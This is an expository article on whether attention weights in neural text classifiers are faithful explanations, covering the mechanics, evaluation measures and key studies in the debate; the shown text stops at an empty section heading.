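# Are attention weights faithful explanations? The criticisms, the replies and the role of the encoder

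## What is an attention weight, and when would it count as an explanation?

Attention is a component of neural networks that merges many vectors into one by taking a weighted sum. A network that processes text usually has one vector for each word, and the attention weights are the numbers that multiply those vectors before the network adds them up. No weight is negative and the weights over one text sum to 1, so they look like shares, such as 67% for one word and 9% for another. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) introduced the mechanism for machine translation, and it spread quickly through natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds software for handling human language.

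Researchers soon also began to shade the words of a text according to their weights and present the heat-map as an explanation of the model's prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019) disputed this reading in *Attention is not Explanation*, and Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied within the year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. The exchange led to so many papers that Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) wrote *Is Attention Explanation?* as an introduction to them. Much of the disagreement depends on what exactly the weights multiply and what one requires of an explanation.

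### From words to a prediction

Bastings and Filippova (2020) point out in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that the debate mostly concerns small text classifiers with a single attention mechanism. Suppose such a classifier must label the review "a dull film" as positive or negative.

The model's first step replaces each word with an embedding, a list of numbers it stores for that word. Jain and Wallace used 300 numbers per word on nearly all their datasets. The embedding of "dull" is the same in every sentence.

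The encoder then turns the embeddings into one vector for each position in the text, called the hidden state hₜ, where t is the position. Depending on its type, the encoder may compute hₜ from the word at position t alone or also from neighbouring words.

Next comes a score. The attention mechanism compares each hidden state with a further vector, the query q, and condenses the comparison into one number, eₜ. In question answering the query represents the question. A film review arrives with no question, and in that case, Bastings and Filippova explain, the model either learns one query during training and uses it for every text, or does without. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*, gloss the learned query as a standing question, "what is the informative word". (Confusingly, they call it the "context vector", a name that most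 other papers keep for the weighted sum at the end of the calculation.)

Two formulas for the score are common. Additive attention, which goes back to Bahdanau and colleagues, uses a small neural network:

eₜ = vᵀ tanh(W₁hₜ + W₂q)

The matrices W₁ and W₂ and the vector v hold numbers that the model learns, and tanh squeezes each component into the range from −1 to 1. Scaled dot-product attention, from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, multiplies the hidden state and the query component by component and adds up the products:

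eₜ = (hₜ · q) / √m

Here m is the number of components in each vector. The division keeps the scores from getting too large. If the components of both vectors are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance m, so vectors with many components tend to give large scores. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the next step, the softmax, into a region where the training signal almost vanishes. Jain and Wallace ran their experiments with both formulas.

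The softmax turns the scores into attention weights:

αₜ = exp(eₜ) / Σₖ exp(eₖ)

The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the total makes the results sum to 1. Because the total includes every word, each weight depends on the rest of the text. If the score for "film" rises and the other scores stay the same, the weight of "dull" falls.

The model then forms the context vector c, the sum of the hidden states, each multiplied by its weight, and passes it to a linear classifier:

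c = Σₜ αₜhₜ

p = σ(θ · c)

The model also learns the vector θ. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) converts any number into a probability, here the probability of "positive". With more than two classes, a second softmax replaces σ.

Now some numbers. Let the scores of "a", "dull" and "film" be 0, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, which add up to 11.11, and the weights come out at about 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. Because the classifier is linear, it makes no difference whether one applies θ to the context vector or to each hidden state separately before weighting:

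θ · c = Σₜ αₜ(θ · hₜ)

One can therefore ask what number the classifier reads off each hidden state. Let the three readings be 0.1, −3.0 and 0.2.

| Word | Score | Attention weight | Classifier's reading | Weight × reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 0 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| dull | 2 | 0.67 | −3.0 | −2.00 |
| film | 1 | 0.24 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

The last column sums to −1.94, and σ(−1.94) is about 0.13. The model gives the review a 13% chance of being positive and labels it negative.

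A heat-map of this prediction would show "dull" in a strong colour and "film" in a paler one, but the weight is only one factor in each product. "Film" holds about a quarter of the attention but contributes next to nothing, because the classifier gets almost nothing from its hidden state. The weight also doesn't show the direction of a word's effect, so "dull" could have a weight of 0.67 and push the prediction either way. Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) recognised these limits early, when they introduced *RETAIN*, a model that predicts illness from the records of a patient's past visits. They warned that the weight alone shows a doctor which visit was influential but not why. To find the contribution of a single diagnosis or drug, they multiplied the attention weight by the other quantities between that input and the output.

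### What the encoder has already mixed in

Choi and colleagues could trace a contribution back to an input because of the encoder they chose. Encoders differ in how much they contextualise, that is, how much information from other words they mix into the hidden state at a given position.

The non-contextual encoder, at one end, treats each word alone. In Jain and Wallace's version, called "average", a linear layer transforms each embedding and a function called ReLU then sets negative values to zero. Wiegreffe and Pinter use a similar encoder, which they call an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), and Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, train some models with no contextualising encoder. In all these models, the hidden state at "dull" is the same vector in every text and holds information only about that word. The softmax can still give the word different weights in different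 texts.

A convolutional encoder slides a window along the text and computes each hidden state from the words inside it. Jain and Wallace combined windows of one, three, five and seven words, so a hidden state could reflect up to three neighbours on either side. *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text* (Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2018) used a window of ten words on hospital discharge summaries. In a long document, each hidden state therefore reflects only nearby words, but in a three-word review it can reflect the whole text.

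Recurrent encoders have no fixed window. They read the text one word at a time and carry a running state along. The gated recurrent unit (GRU), which Yang and colleagues used, updates that state by the rule

hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ h̃ₜ

where h̃ₜ is a candidate state that the unit computes from the current word and the previous state, ⊙ means multiplication component by component, and the gate zₜ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old state gives way to the new. The LSTM (long short-term memory) works on similar lines with a separate memory cell. A bidirectional version, the BiLSTM or bidirectional GRU, makes one pass from left to right and another from right to left and joins the two states at each position. Every hidden state can then carry information from every word. Bahdanau and colleagues wanted exactly this for translation. They expected each state to summarise the whole sentence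 with a focus on the words nearby, since recurrent networks retain recent input better than distant input.

BERT, a language model pretrained on large amounts of text and then adapted to particular tasks, uses the encoder of the transformer, the architecture of Vaswani and colleagues. In each layer, every position takes a weighted sum over all positions in the layer below, so a single step connects any two words, however far apart, whereas a recurrent encoder must pass the information along word by word. A transformer encoder also contains many sets of attention weights of its own, which brings further difficulties.

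"The attention weight of a word" is therefore shorthand, because the weight belongs to a hidden state. Applying it to the word at the same position is an extra inference, and how safe that inference is depends on the encoder. With a non-contextual encoder, the 0.24 on "film" is a weight on information about "film". With a BiLSTM, the hidden state at that position may also contain the information that somebody has just called the film dull, and a heat-map of the weights would not show this. In 2016, Choi and colleagues kept each visit's vector a plain linear embedding and used recurrent networks only to generate the weights, because they thought recurrence in the hidden states hinders interpretation.

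### Why people took the weights for reasons

The habit of reading attention weights as explanations began with machine translation. The model of Bahdanau and colleagues computes a new set of weights over the English sentence for each French word it produces, and a plot of those weights looks like a table of which word translates which. For example, when the model translates "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", the weight for "zone" falls on "Area", the third word of the English phrase. Bahdanau and colleagues took these plots to show which positions in the English sentence the model "considered more important". Anyone who knows both languages can check such a plot, because words in one sentence have counterparts in the other.

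A label such as "negative" has no counterpart in the text. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) seem to have had this in mind in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* when they called attention "an important way to explain the workings of neural models", at least for tasks like translation or summarisation, in which the model aligns inputs with outputs. Jain and Wallace quoted the sentence three years later as the common view in NLP but left out the qualification. By then the qualification arguably no longer matched practice, because Yang and colleagues, who classified reviews and questions from the web, had already written that attention "provides insight into which words and sentences contribute to the classification decision".

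People read attention weights as explanations partly because the weights are convenient. The model produces one number per word, on a fixed scale, in the course of making its prediction. It also learns to assign these weights as part of its training to predict well, so it is easy to assume that its prediction depends on the words with large weights.

The claim had practical importance in medicine. Mullenbach and colleagues built a model that assigns diagnosis and procedure codes to discharge summaries, with a separate set of attention weights for each code, and they wanted it to show clinicians the passage behind each code. To test this, they gave a physician short snippets selected by attention and by three other methods, without saying which method had selected each one, and asked how informative each snippet was about the code. They concluded that attention "identifies meaningful explanations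 for each code assignment".

### Faithful and plausible

The physician judged whether a snippet was a good reason for the code, but medical expertise can't establish whether the model assigned the code because of that snippet. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) name these two properties in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction.

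An explanation can be plausible without being at all faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. They worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. For example, a judge might see a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive account of it, and mistake that account for the actual basis for the prediction.

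They draw two rules for testing faithfulness from this. A test should not use people's opinions of the explanation, since people who already knew how the model worked would not need one. It should not use correct labels either, because an explanation can correctly describe why a model gave a wrong answer. Serrano and Smith agree about wrong answers. Researchers disagree about which of the two properties matters for attention, and Wiegreffe and Pinter make the answer to the whole question depend on it, but the experiments that began the debate were about faithfulness.

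"The process by which the model reached its prediction" is still too vague to test, so the experimenters narrowed it in different ways. Jain and Wallace asked whether the input words with high weights are responsible for the output. Serrano and Smith used the weights to rank the hidden states and asked whether the top-ranked states matter most to what the classifier does next. They describe this as the lowest standard that attention might be expected to meet, since it ignores everything that happens before the attention layer. Weights could meet it and still be misleading about which words matter. In the BiLSTM version of the example, the state at "film" might matter a good deal because it carries information from "dull".

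### Measures of importance and of difference

Researchers have no list of the true reasons for a network's prediction, so they can't check attention weights against one. They compare the weights with other measures of importance, or change part of the model or its input and see how the output changes.

**Gradient importance** is how strongly the output responds to a small change in one input word. Jain and Wallace computed it with the attention weights held fixed, to find how far the prediction moves when a word changes slightly but keeps the weight shown in the heat-map. Bastings and Filippova distinguish sensitivity from saliency. The size of the gradient measures sensitivity, which is how much a change in the word would change the output. The gradient multiplied by the word's embedding measures saliency, which is how much the word as it stands contributes. Jain and Wallace differentiated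 with respect to the entry that marks which word is present, which by the chain rule gives the absolute value of saliency.

**Leave-one-out importance** is how much the output changes when one input word is removed. Suppose the encoder in the example is non-contextual, so removing a word doesn't change the other hidden states. Without "dull", the softmax gives "a" a weight of 0.27 and "film" a weight of 0.73, and the probability of "positive" rises from 0.13 to 0.54. Removing "film" changes the probability by 0.06, and removing "a" changes it by 0.02.

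An **erasure test** extends this to several items. The experimenter removes them from most to least important, according to the ranking being tested, and watches the output. A change in the predicted class is a decision flip, and deleting "dull" causes one, since 0.54 falls on the positive side. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) reports how often removing the top-ranked word flips the decision, and the average fraction of words that must be removed to flip it. A ranking is better if it flips the decision with fewer removals. Ideally one would compare each ranking with the smallest set of items that flips the decision, but the number of possible sets grows exponentially with the length of the text, so Serrano and Smith compare rankings with one another.

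The effect of erasing a word can depend on whether we delete it from the input or set its attention weight to zero. Serrano and Smith set the weight to zero and then rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1. Without rescaling, the context vector would shrink towards zero in a way that never occurred in the classifier's training. With a non-contextual encoder, the two methods give the same result, 0.54 in the example. With a BiLSTM, the results may differ, because deleting "dull" also changes the hidden states at "a" and "film", while setting its weight to zero leaves in those states whatever they have absorbed from it. Bastings and Filippova mention that a text with words deleted may also be unlike anything in the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone.

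Most of the papers use the **Kendall correlation** to measure how closely two rankings agree. It is the number of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs (ties need a small correction). Attention and leave-one-out importance both rank the words in the example as "dull", "film", "a", so the correlation is 1. If "film" and "a" were swapped in one ranking, it would fall to (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. Every pair counts equally, even though most pairs in a 200-word review are of words that hardly matter to the prediction.

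For changes in the output, Jain and Wallace use the **total variation distance**, half the summed absolute difference between two probability distributions:

TVD(p, q) = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

With two classes, this distance is the change in the probability of either class. Removing "dull" gives a distance of 0.42, which is the difference between the unrounded values of 0.54 and 0.13.

To compare two sets of attention weights they use the **Jensen-Shannon divergence**. It takes the average of the two distributions, ᾱ, and measures how far each one lies from it:

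JSD(α, β) = ½ KL(α ‖ ᾱ) + ½ KL(β ‖ ᾱ), where KL(α ‖ ᾱ) = Σₜ αₜ ln(αₜ / ᾱₜ)

The result is 0 for identical weights and at most ln 2 (about 0.69), which it reaches only when no word has a nonzero weight in both sets. In the example, swapping the weights of "a" and "dull", so that "a" gets 0.67 and "dull" gets 0.09, gives a divergence of about 0.25. Serrano and Smith apply the same formula to the model's outputs, so their Jensen-Shannon figures measure changes in the prediction, while Jain and Wallace's measure changes in the weights.

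## Do attention weights point to the inputs that drive the prediction?

In 2019, two groups independently tested whether attention weights identify the inputs that drive a model's prediction. Jain and Wallace compared the ranking of words by attention weight with rankings by two other measures of importance. Serrano and Smith removed hidden states at the attention layer and checked whether the prediction changed. Both groups found attention an unreliable guide to the important inputs in models with recurrent encoders. Both kinds of test have since drawn objections, some stronger than others.

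### Attention compared with gradients and deletions

Jain and Wallace trained models with BiLSTM encoders for classification, question answering and inference. For classification they used film reviews (single sentences in SST, whole reviews in IMDB), tweets that may report a drug's side effects, newsgroup posts about baseball or hockey, news items about business or world affairs, and hospital discharge summaries, from which a model had to recognise diabetes or tell chronic from acute anaemia. For question answering they used CNN news articles and three bAbI tasks, which pair artificial stories with simple questions about who is where. For inference they used the SNLI dataset, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For every test text they computed the Kendall correlation of the attention weights with gradient importance and with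 leave-one-out importance.

The gradient calculation required a decision about the attention weights. A change in the word at position s affects the output in two ways: it alters the hidden states, and it alters the scores and therefore the weights. If z = θ · c is the number that the classifier converts into a probability, the derivative has one sum for each effect:

∂z/∂xₛ = Σₜ αₜ (θ · ∂hₜ/∂xₛ) + Σₜ (∂αₜ/∂xₛ)(θ · hₜ)

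Jain and Wallace wanted to measure a word's effect with attention held at the weights shown in the heat-map, so they kept only the sum on the left. Their measure therefore leaves out any effect a word has by changing how much attention other words receive. Leave-one-out importance includes that effect, because it removes the word and the model then processes the remaining text from scratch, computing new weights. It gave broadly similar correlations.

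The table gives the mean correlations for a selection of the datasets. Where a cell has several figures, each belongs to one predicted class.

| Dataset | Average length in words | Attention and gradient | Attention and leave-one-out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball / hockey) | 115 | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.05 / 0.14 |
| bAbI, task 2 | 67 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| CNN | 761 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| IMDB (negative / positive) | 179 | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.30 / 0.31 |
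| SST (negative / positive) | 19 | 0.40 / 0.38 | 0.34 / 0.33 |
| SNLI (three classes) | 14 | 0.36 / 0.42 / 0.40 | 0.44 / 0.43 / 0.44 |
| Diabetes (no / yes) | 1,858 | 0.47 / 0.38 | 0.44 / 0.38 |

Ties aside, a correlation of 0.40 means that two rankings put 70% of the word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. At 0.08, they agree on 54%. Statistical significance doesn't help much in interpreting these figures, because a long text has enough words to make even a weak correlation significant. The correlation with gradients was significant for practically every IMDB review but for only about 59% of the shorter SST sentences, although the mean correlations are close.

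Jain and Wallace admit that it is subjective how high the correlation must be before one can trust the weights. Their better argument is that gradient and leave-one-out importance usually agreed with each other more closely than either agreed with attention, by more than 0.2 on average, with SNLI as the exception. They also report better agreement on tasks where a few words almost settle the answer, such as recognising diabetes. The diabetes figures fit this only partly, because the correlations were lower for the summaries that the model labelled as diabetes than for the rest.

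### Noise from words that hardly matter

The order of the unimportant words can affect a Kendall correlation more than the order of the important ones. Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, illustrate this with the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great." One hypothetical method gives "great" a score of 1.00 and the six other words scores that rise from 0.01 to 0.06. Another gives "great" 0.80 and the other words scores that fall from 0.06 to 0.01. Most readers would consider these the same explanation, but their Kendall correlation is (6 − 15)/21, or −0.43, because only the six pairs that include "great" are in the same order in both rankings and the other fifteen are reversed. The Pearson correlation, which compares the scores themselves rather than their ranks, is 0.99.

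Something similar happens with real models. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) shows the heat-maps that several methods produced for one film-review sentence. Most highlight roughly the same words, yet the average Kendall correlation between the heat-maps is 0.01.

Jain and Wallace saw this problem and gave two answers. First, noise from irrelevant words should also lower the correlation between gradient and leave-one-out importance, but that correlation was clearly higher. Second, the noise should lower the correlations in models with a non-contextual encoder, and those were higher too. The first answer is weaker than it looks, because the gradient is roughly a first-order estimate of what a larger change to the word would do. Gradient and leave-one-out importance may therefore agree even on the order of words that hardly matter, while there is no particular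 reason to expect attention weights to match that order.

Jain and Wallace concede that attention may still agree with the other measures about the few top-ranked words. Testing this requires deciding how many words to count as top-ranked. Neely and colleagues note that a systematic rule for this is hard to find across models, tasks and datasets, and that attempts have had mixed results.

Jukić and colleagues recommend the Pearson correlation instead. They used Jain and Wallace's BiLSTM model to compare several attribution methods, which give each input a share of the credit for a prediction. The Pearson correlations were higher than the Kendall ones, for instance 0.60 against 0.28 for one pair of methods on IMDB. Part of such a gap is only a difference of scale. For two normally distributed variables, a Pearson correlation of 0.64 corresponds to a Kendall correlation of 0.44, so scale alone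 could explain the gap for another of their pairs, which had 0.64 and 0.43. The IMDB gap is larger and probably does reflect noise in the ranks. These comparisons did not include attention, but Neely and colleagues' did, and their results were similar with either coefficient. A better coefficient may therefore raise the correlations somewhat, but there is little sign that it would close the gap between attention and the other methods.

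### Agreement as a test of faithfulness

A more basic worry is that the other measures may themselves be wrong. Jain and Wallace say, with good reason, that they do not treat gradients as ground truth. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, built four LSTM classifiers for strings of symbols, whose workings are completely known, and tested five attribution methods on them. All five produced wrong heat-maps, even though the networks solved their tasks perfectly. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, describes an experiment on image classifiers in which researchers randomised either the network's learned parameters or the labels in its training data. Only two of the attribution methods fully passed this test. The others produced very similar heat-maps whether or not the network had learned anything, although a later analysis traced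 some of these failures to the particular combination of network and task.

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, attack the idea of testing by agreement altogether. They compared attention with five newer attribution methods:

- LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs on many partly masked copies of the text.
- Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.
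- DeepLIFT compares the activations inside the network with those for a reference input.
- Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP build on Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT to approximate a rule from game theory for dividing credit.

They applied all of these to 500 texts from each of five datasets, using Jain and Wallace's BiLSTM design and DistilBERT, a small transformer. On DistilBERT, the five methods had an average Kendall correlation of only 0.11 with one another, leaving out pairs in which one method is built on the other. Their correlation with a summary of the model's attention weights was 0.17. Neely and colleagues conclude that agreement is a bad test of faithfulness. If disagreement proved a method unfaithful, at most one of the methods could be close to the truth. They also doubt that a single ideal ranking exists, because if two words in a pair of sentences contradict each other, it is not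 clear which should rank higher.

Their BiLSTM results undermine Jain and Wallace less than this conclusion suggests. In that model, the five methods had an average correlation of 0.43 with one another and only 0.18 with attention, a pattern Jain and Wallace had also found with simpler measures. The similarity between gradient-based methods explains only part of this gap, because LIME uses no gradients and still reached 0.65 with Integrated Gradients on IMDB, while attention stayed between 0.20 and 0.25 with every method. On SNLI, again an exception, DeepLIFT correlated better with attention (0.32) than with LIME (0.17).

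A method that disagrees with the others is not necessarily wrong. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method depends on choices, such as how to define a word's absence and which input to use for comparison. In their view, it usually makes little sense to ask which of two differing methods is correct, because they measure different things. They report that an earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks found a median rank correlation below 0.5. That comparison, *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), suggests that disagreement may increase with model complexity, which would fit the drop in agreement from the BiLSTM to DistilBERT. Jukić and colleagues take the opposite view to Sarpong and Commey. They maintain that a trained model can have only one true ranking of its inputs for a given decision, so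 if two methods disagree, at least one must be unfaithful.

Part of Jain and Wallace's result holds whether or not leave-one-out scores measure a word's true importance, because they do measure how deleting the word changes the model's output. The attention weights of a BiLSTM model predict these changes only loosely, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.44, at least over the whole ranking. Readers of a heat-map, however, often assume that deleting the darkest words would change the prediction most.

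### Removing hidden states at the attention layer

Serrano and Smith tested attention weights without needing a trusted measure of importance. They trained 24 classifiers to predict the topic of Yahoo Answers questions or the rating of IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews. Half of the models apply attention to all the words in a text. The others follow the hierarchical design of Yang and colleagues, in which a final attention layer weights whole sentences. Sixteen models have a recurrent or convolutional encoder, and eight have no encoder. Serrano and Smith tested only the last attention layer of each model.

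When Serrano and Smith zero one attention weight and rescale the others, the context vector changes from c to c′, and the difference is

c′ − c = (αₜ / (1 − αₜ)) (c − hₜ)

The change from removing a hidden state grows with its attention weight, but also depends on how far the state is from the weighted average. A state very close to the average can have a large weight and still make almost no difference when removed.

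In the **single-weight test**, Serrano and Smith removed the item with the highest weight, put it back, and then removed another item chosen at random. They compared the two changes in the output using Jensen-Shannon divergence. Removing the item with the highest weight nearly always had the larger effect, and in most of the exceptions the two weights were nearly equal. This favours attention, but even when the weights differed by 0.4, the two effects were often almost the same.

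Decision flips gave similarly mixed results. In the hierarchical models with recurrent encoders, removing the sentence with the highest attention weight changed the predicted class, while removing a random sentence did not, in 8% to 12% of documents, depending on the dataset. The reverse happened in only 1% to 3%. But in more than 85% of documents, removing the top sentence did not change the prediction, even though the average text had between 4 and 16 sentences. Serrano and Smith suggest that the evidence is often redundant. For example, a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to classify it.

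If the evidence is spread out, several items have to be removed together. In the **ranking test**, Serrano and Smith therefore erased items in the order given by each of four rankings and counted how many removals it took to flip the decision. The first ranking was random, the second followed the attention weights, and the third followed the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each attention weight. Since the classifier is linear, this gradient reflects how strongly a hidden state favours the predicted class over the others. In the example of "a dull film", it corresponds to the classifier's readings, with the signs reversed because the prediction is negative. The fourth ranking used the gradient multiplied by the attention weight, which corresponds to the column of products in the same example.

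The attention ranking often flipped decisions with fewer removals than the random ranking, but the gradient ranking usually needed even fewer. In ten of the sixteen models with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking on more than half of the test texts. In all sixteen, the texts where the gradient ranking needed fewer removals outnumbered those where the attention ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1. The product ranking often did slightly better than the gradient ranking alone.

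Unlike a correlation, this argument does not require the gradient ranking to be faithful. If removing five states flips the decision and the attention ranking needs twenty, then the attention ranking did not give a smallest set sufficient to flip it, however the five were found. For most models, the states removed in gradient order before the flip held about 0.25 less of the total attention than those removed in attention order. The two rankings must therefore differ among heavily weighted states too, not just among the unimportant words that are a problem for the Kendall correlation.

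The comparison favours the gradient in one respect, because the gradient has a sign and the attention weight does not. Removing states in order of attention will sometimes remove evidence against the predicted class, which strengthens the prediction, so some of the gradient's lead probably comes from its sign. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that one could expect attention to mark states that push towards any class, not just the predicted one, but their test does not measure this. Still, the missing sign is itself a defect for a reader who takes the dark words in a heat-map as reasons for the label.

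In 14 of the 24 models, removing only the item with the highest attention weight flipped more decisions than removing only the item with the highest gradient. This is probably because the gradient ignores how much of a state enters the context vector, so the state it ranks first may have a tiny weight. The gradient's overall lead must come from decisions that take several removals to flip. In all 24 models, removing the item with the highest product of gradient and weight flipped more decisions than removing the item with the highest weight.

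Whichever ranking Serrano and Smith used to remove hidden states, many decisions flipped very late. Some of the models compute attention over hundreds of words, and in several cases the median text kept its label until they had removed nearly every hidden state. A softmax typically produces a few large weights and many small ones, and readers naturally look at the large ones, but the decision often held until many of the states with small weights had been removed too. A list of several hundred states would not be much use as an explanation, even if it were correct.

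All of this concerns hidden states rather than input words, so Serrano and Smith's standard is lower than Jain and Wallace's. Weights that fail the lower standard can hardly describe the model's whole calculation from input to prediction.

Attention can meet the higher standard without meeting the lower one. Suppose a BiLSTM copies the information from "dull" into the hidden states at "a" and "film". Setting the weight of "dull" to zero then changes little, so attention fails the test at the attention layer. But deleting the word from the text might still flip the decision, which would mean the large weight on "dull" pointed to the right word. Serrano and Smith suspect that recurrent encoders spread the evidence across many positions in this way. Jain and Wallace's leave-one-out results are therefore needed as well, because those results come from deleting actual words.

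### Texts unlike the training data

A text with missing words may be unlike the training data, which is a problem for both erasure tests and leave-one-out importance. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) points out that neural networks tend to give lower probabilities to unfamiliar inputs, so the output may drop because the text is strange rather than because the missing word is important. The paper proposes replacing the word with plausible alternatives instead of a blank, and averaging the outputs weighted by how likely each alternative is in that position.

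Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think that the usual form of this objection misidentifies the problem. If removing words changes a particular trained model's output, the removal is clearly the cause. Their concern is that training teaches the model nothing about such inputs, so its response to them depends heavily on accidents such as the random numbers used to start training. Suppose a model has learned to judge the sentiment of single words. If the word is replaced with a mask symbol, every importance score depends on the model's output for that symbol, which was not in its training data. Their remedy is to add copies of the training texts with most words removed at random. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets.

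Serrano and Smith's models had no such training, but the problem is probably milder for them because only a linear layer and a softmax follow the attention. A linear layer's score for a mixture of hidden states is the same mixture of their separate scores, so an unfamiliar mixture can't produce the erratic behaviour one might fear from a deep network. This reasoning doesn't apply when words are deleted before a BiLSTM.

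Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, avoid unfamiliar inputs by retraining. They mask the 10% of words that a measure ranks highest, train a new model on the masked texts, use it to recompute the importance of the remaining words, mask another 10%, and so on. If performance falls faster than it does with random masking, they count the measure as faithful to some degree. The score is the area between the two performance curves. A score of 0% means the measure is no better than random masking, and 100% means performance drops immediately to its level on fully masked texts. They compare attention with three gradient-based measures, using the BiLSTM model and eight of the datasets from Jain and Wallace.

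| Dataset | Attention | Best of the three gradient-based measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anaemia | 7.6% | 4.9% |
| Diabetes | 66.5% | 57.4% |
| IMDB | 29.8% | 32.5% |
| SNLI | 36.5% | 18.7% |
| SST | 15.7% | 37.8% |
| bAbI, task 1 | 66.5% | 71.2% |
| bAbI, task 2 | 75.4% | 66.7% |
| bAbI, task 3 | 77.7% | 73.0% |

Attention is among the best measures on every dataset except SST, though many of the differences are within the margins of error. On the second bAbI task, attention had a correlation of only 0.17 with gradients, but it gets one of its highest scores here. Only a few words matter in these artificial stories, and the Kendall correlation is least informative in that situation. Madsen and colleagues also found that performance tended to fall most in the first one or two rounds of masking, so the measures were most reliable for the words they ranked highest.

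These results are the best evidence in attention's favour on recurrent models, but because each round trains a new model, the scores describe a type of model on a dataset and not the reasons behind a single model's prediction. The scores also depend on performance against the correct labels, which Jacovi and Goldberg would keep out of a test of faithfulness. To get a positive score, a measure only has to find informative words more often than chance would, and Serrano and Smith's attention ranking usually beat chance too.

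Redundant evidence makes any removal test hard to interpret. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, give the example of a model that answers yes if either of two words is present. When both are present, removing one doesn't change the answer, so the first word removed appears useless. Retraining can also mislead, because the new model may reach the same accuracy by using a word that the old model ignored. Partly for this reason, Madsen and colleagues recompute the importance scores in every round. Once the new model relies on the other word, a faithful measure should give that word a high score in the next round.

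### Reviews in which only "a" and "the" matter

Zhou and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which they knew in advance which words were informative. They took 12,000 beer reviews and gave each a label at random, so that the original text could not predict it. Then they changed every article to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. A model can do better than guessing only by using the articles. Their BiLSTM model with attention was more than 97% accurate.

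The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention. Their average share of the attention over eleven training runs was 10.3%. In two further versions, the articles in one half of each review matched the label and those in the other half were uninformative. The informative articles, about 4% of the words, received between 12% and 16% of the attention on average, but the share varied greatly between training runs. In one run they received nearly all the attention, but this did not happen again when Zhou and colleagues repeated the training.

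The objections to the 2019 tests do not apply to this experiment, because it does not depend on rank correlations, gradients, agreement between methods or erased text. It has other limits, since the evidence in real reviews is not all in the articles, and a review usually contains several articles, any one of which reveals the label. The BiLSTM can also carry that information to every other position, so a large weight on "beer" may be a weight on a hidden state that already contains the answer. This does not harm the classifier's predictions, but a person looking at the heat-map would see "beer" highlighted and could not tell that the prediction depended on "a" and "the".

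## Can different attention weights give the same prediction, and what would that prove?

Correlation and removal tests check whether the model's own weights pick out the inputs that matter to the prediction. Jain and Wallace also tried replacing those weights with different ones. If a film review gets a negative label because the model attended to "waste", attending to some other word should produce a different output. If it doesn't, two conflicting heat-maps fit the same prediction, and Jain and Wallace see little reason to present either as its explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter aimed their reply at this part of the paper.

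### Shuffling the weights

For each test text, Jain and Wallace used the trained model to compute hidden states, attention weights and a prediction. They then kept the hidden states fixed, randomly shuffled the weights across positions, and ran the classifier on the resulting context vector. They repeated this 100 times and took the median total variation distance between the new outputs and the original.

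For "a dull film" with a non-contextual encoder, shuffling the weights would change the output by a median of about 0.22, because most shuffles take the large weight away from "dull". The change was often much smaller for real reviews. Jain and Wallace's main illustration is a review that calls a film "a waste of time". Their BiLSTM model gives it a 0.01 chance of being positive, and shuffling its weights changed the output by a median of 0.006. They found many texts in which one word had a large weight but shuffling barely changed the output. This can happen when the hidden states are nearly alike because, as *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) points out, moving weight between two identical vectors changes nothing.

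The median describes a typical shuffle of one text, so it can miss shuffles that change the label. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) shuffled the attention weights of similar classifiers and measured accuracy. Accuracy fell from 96.4% to 95.5% on AG News and from 90.7% to 85.6% on IMDB. The IMDB model made about 55% more errors, although they call the effect of altered weights in text classification small.

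### Searching for the most different weights

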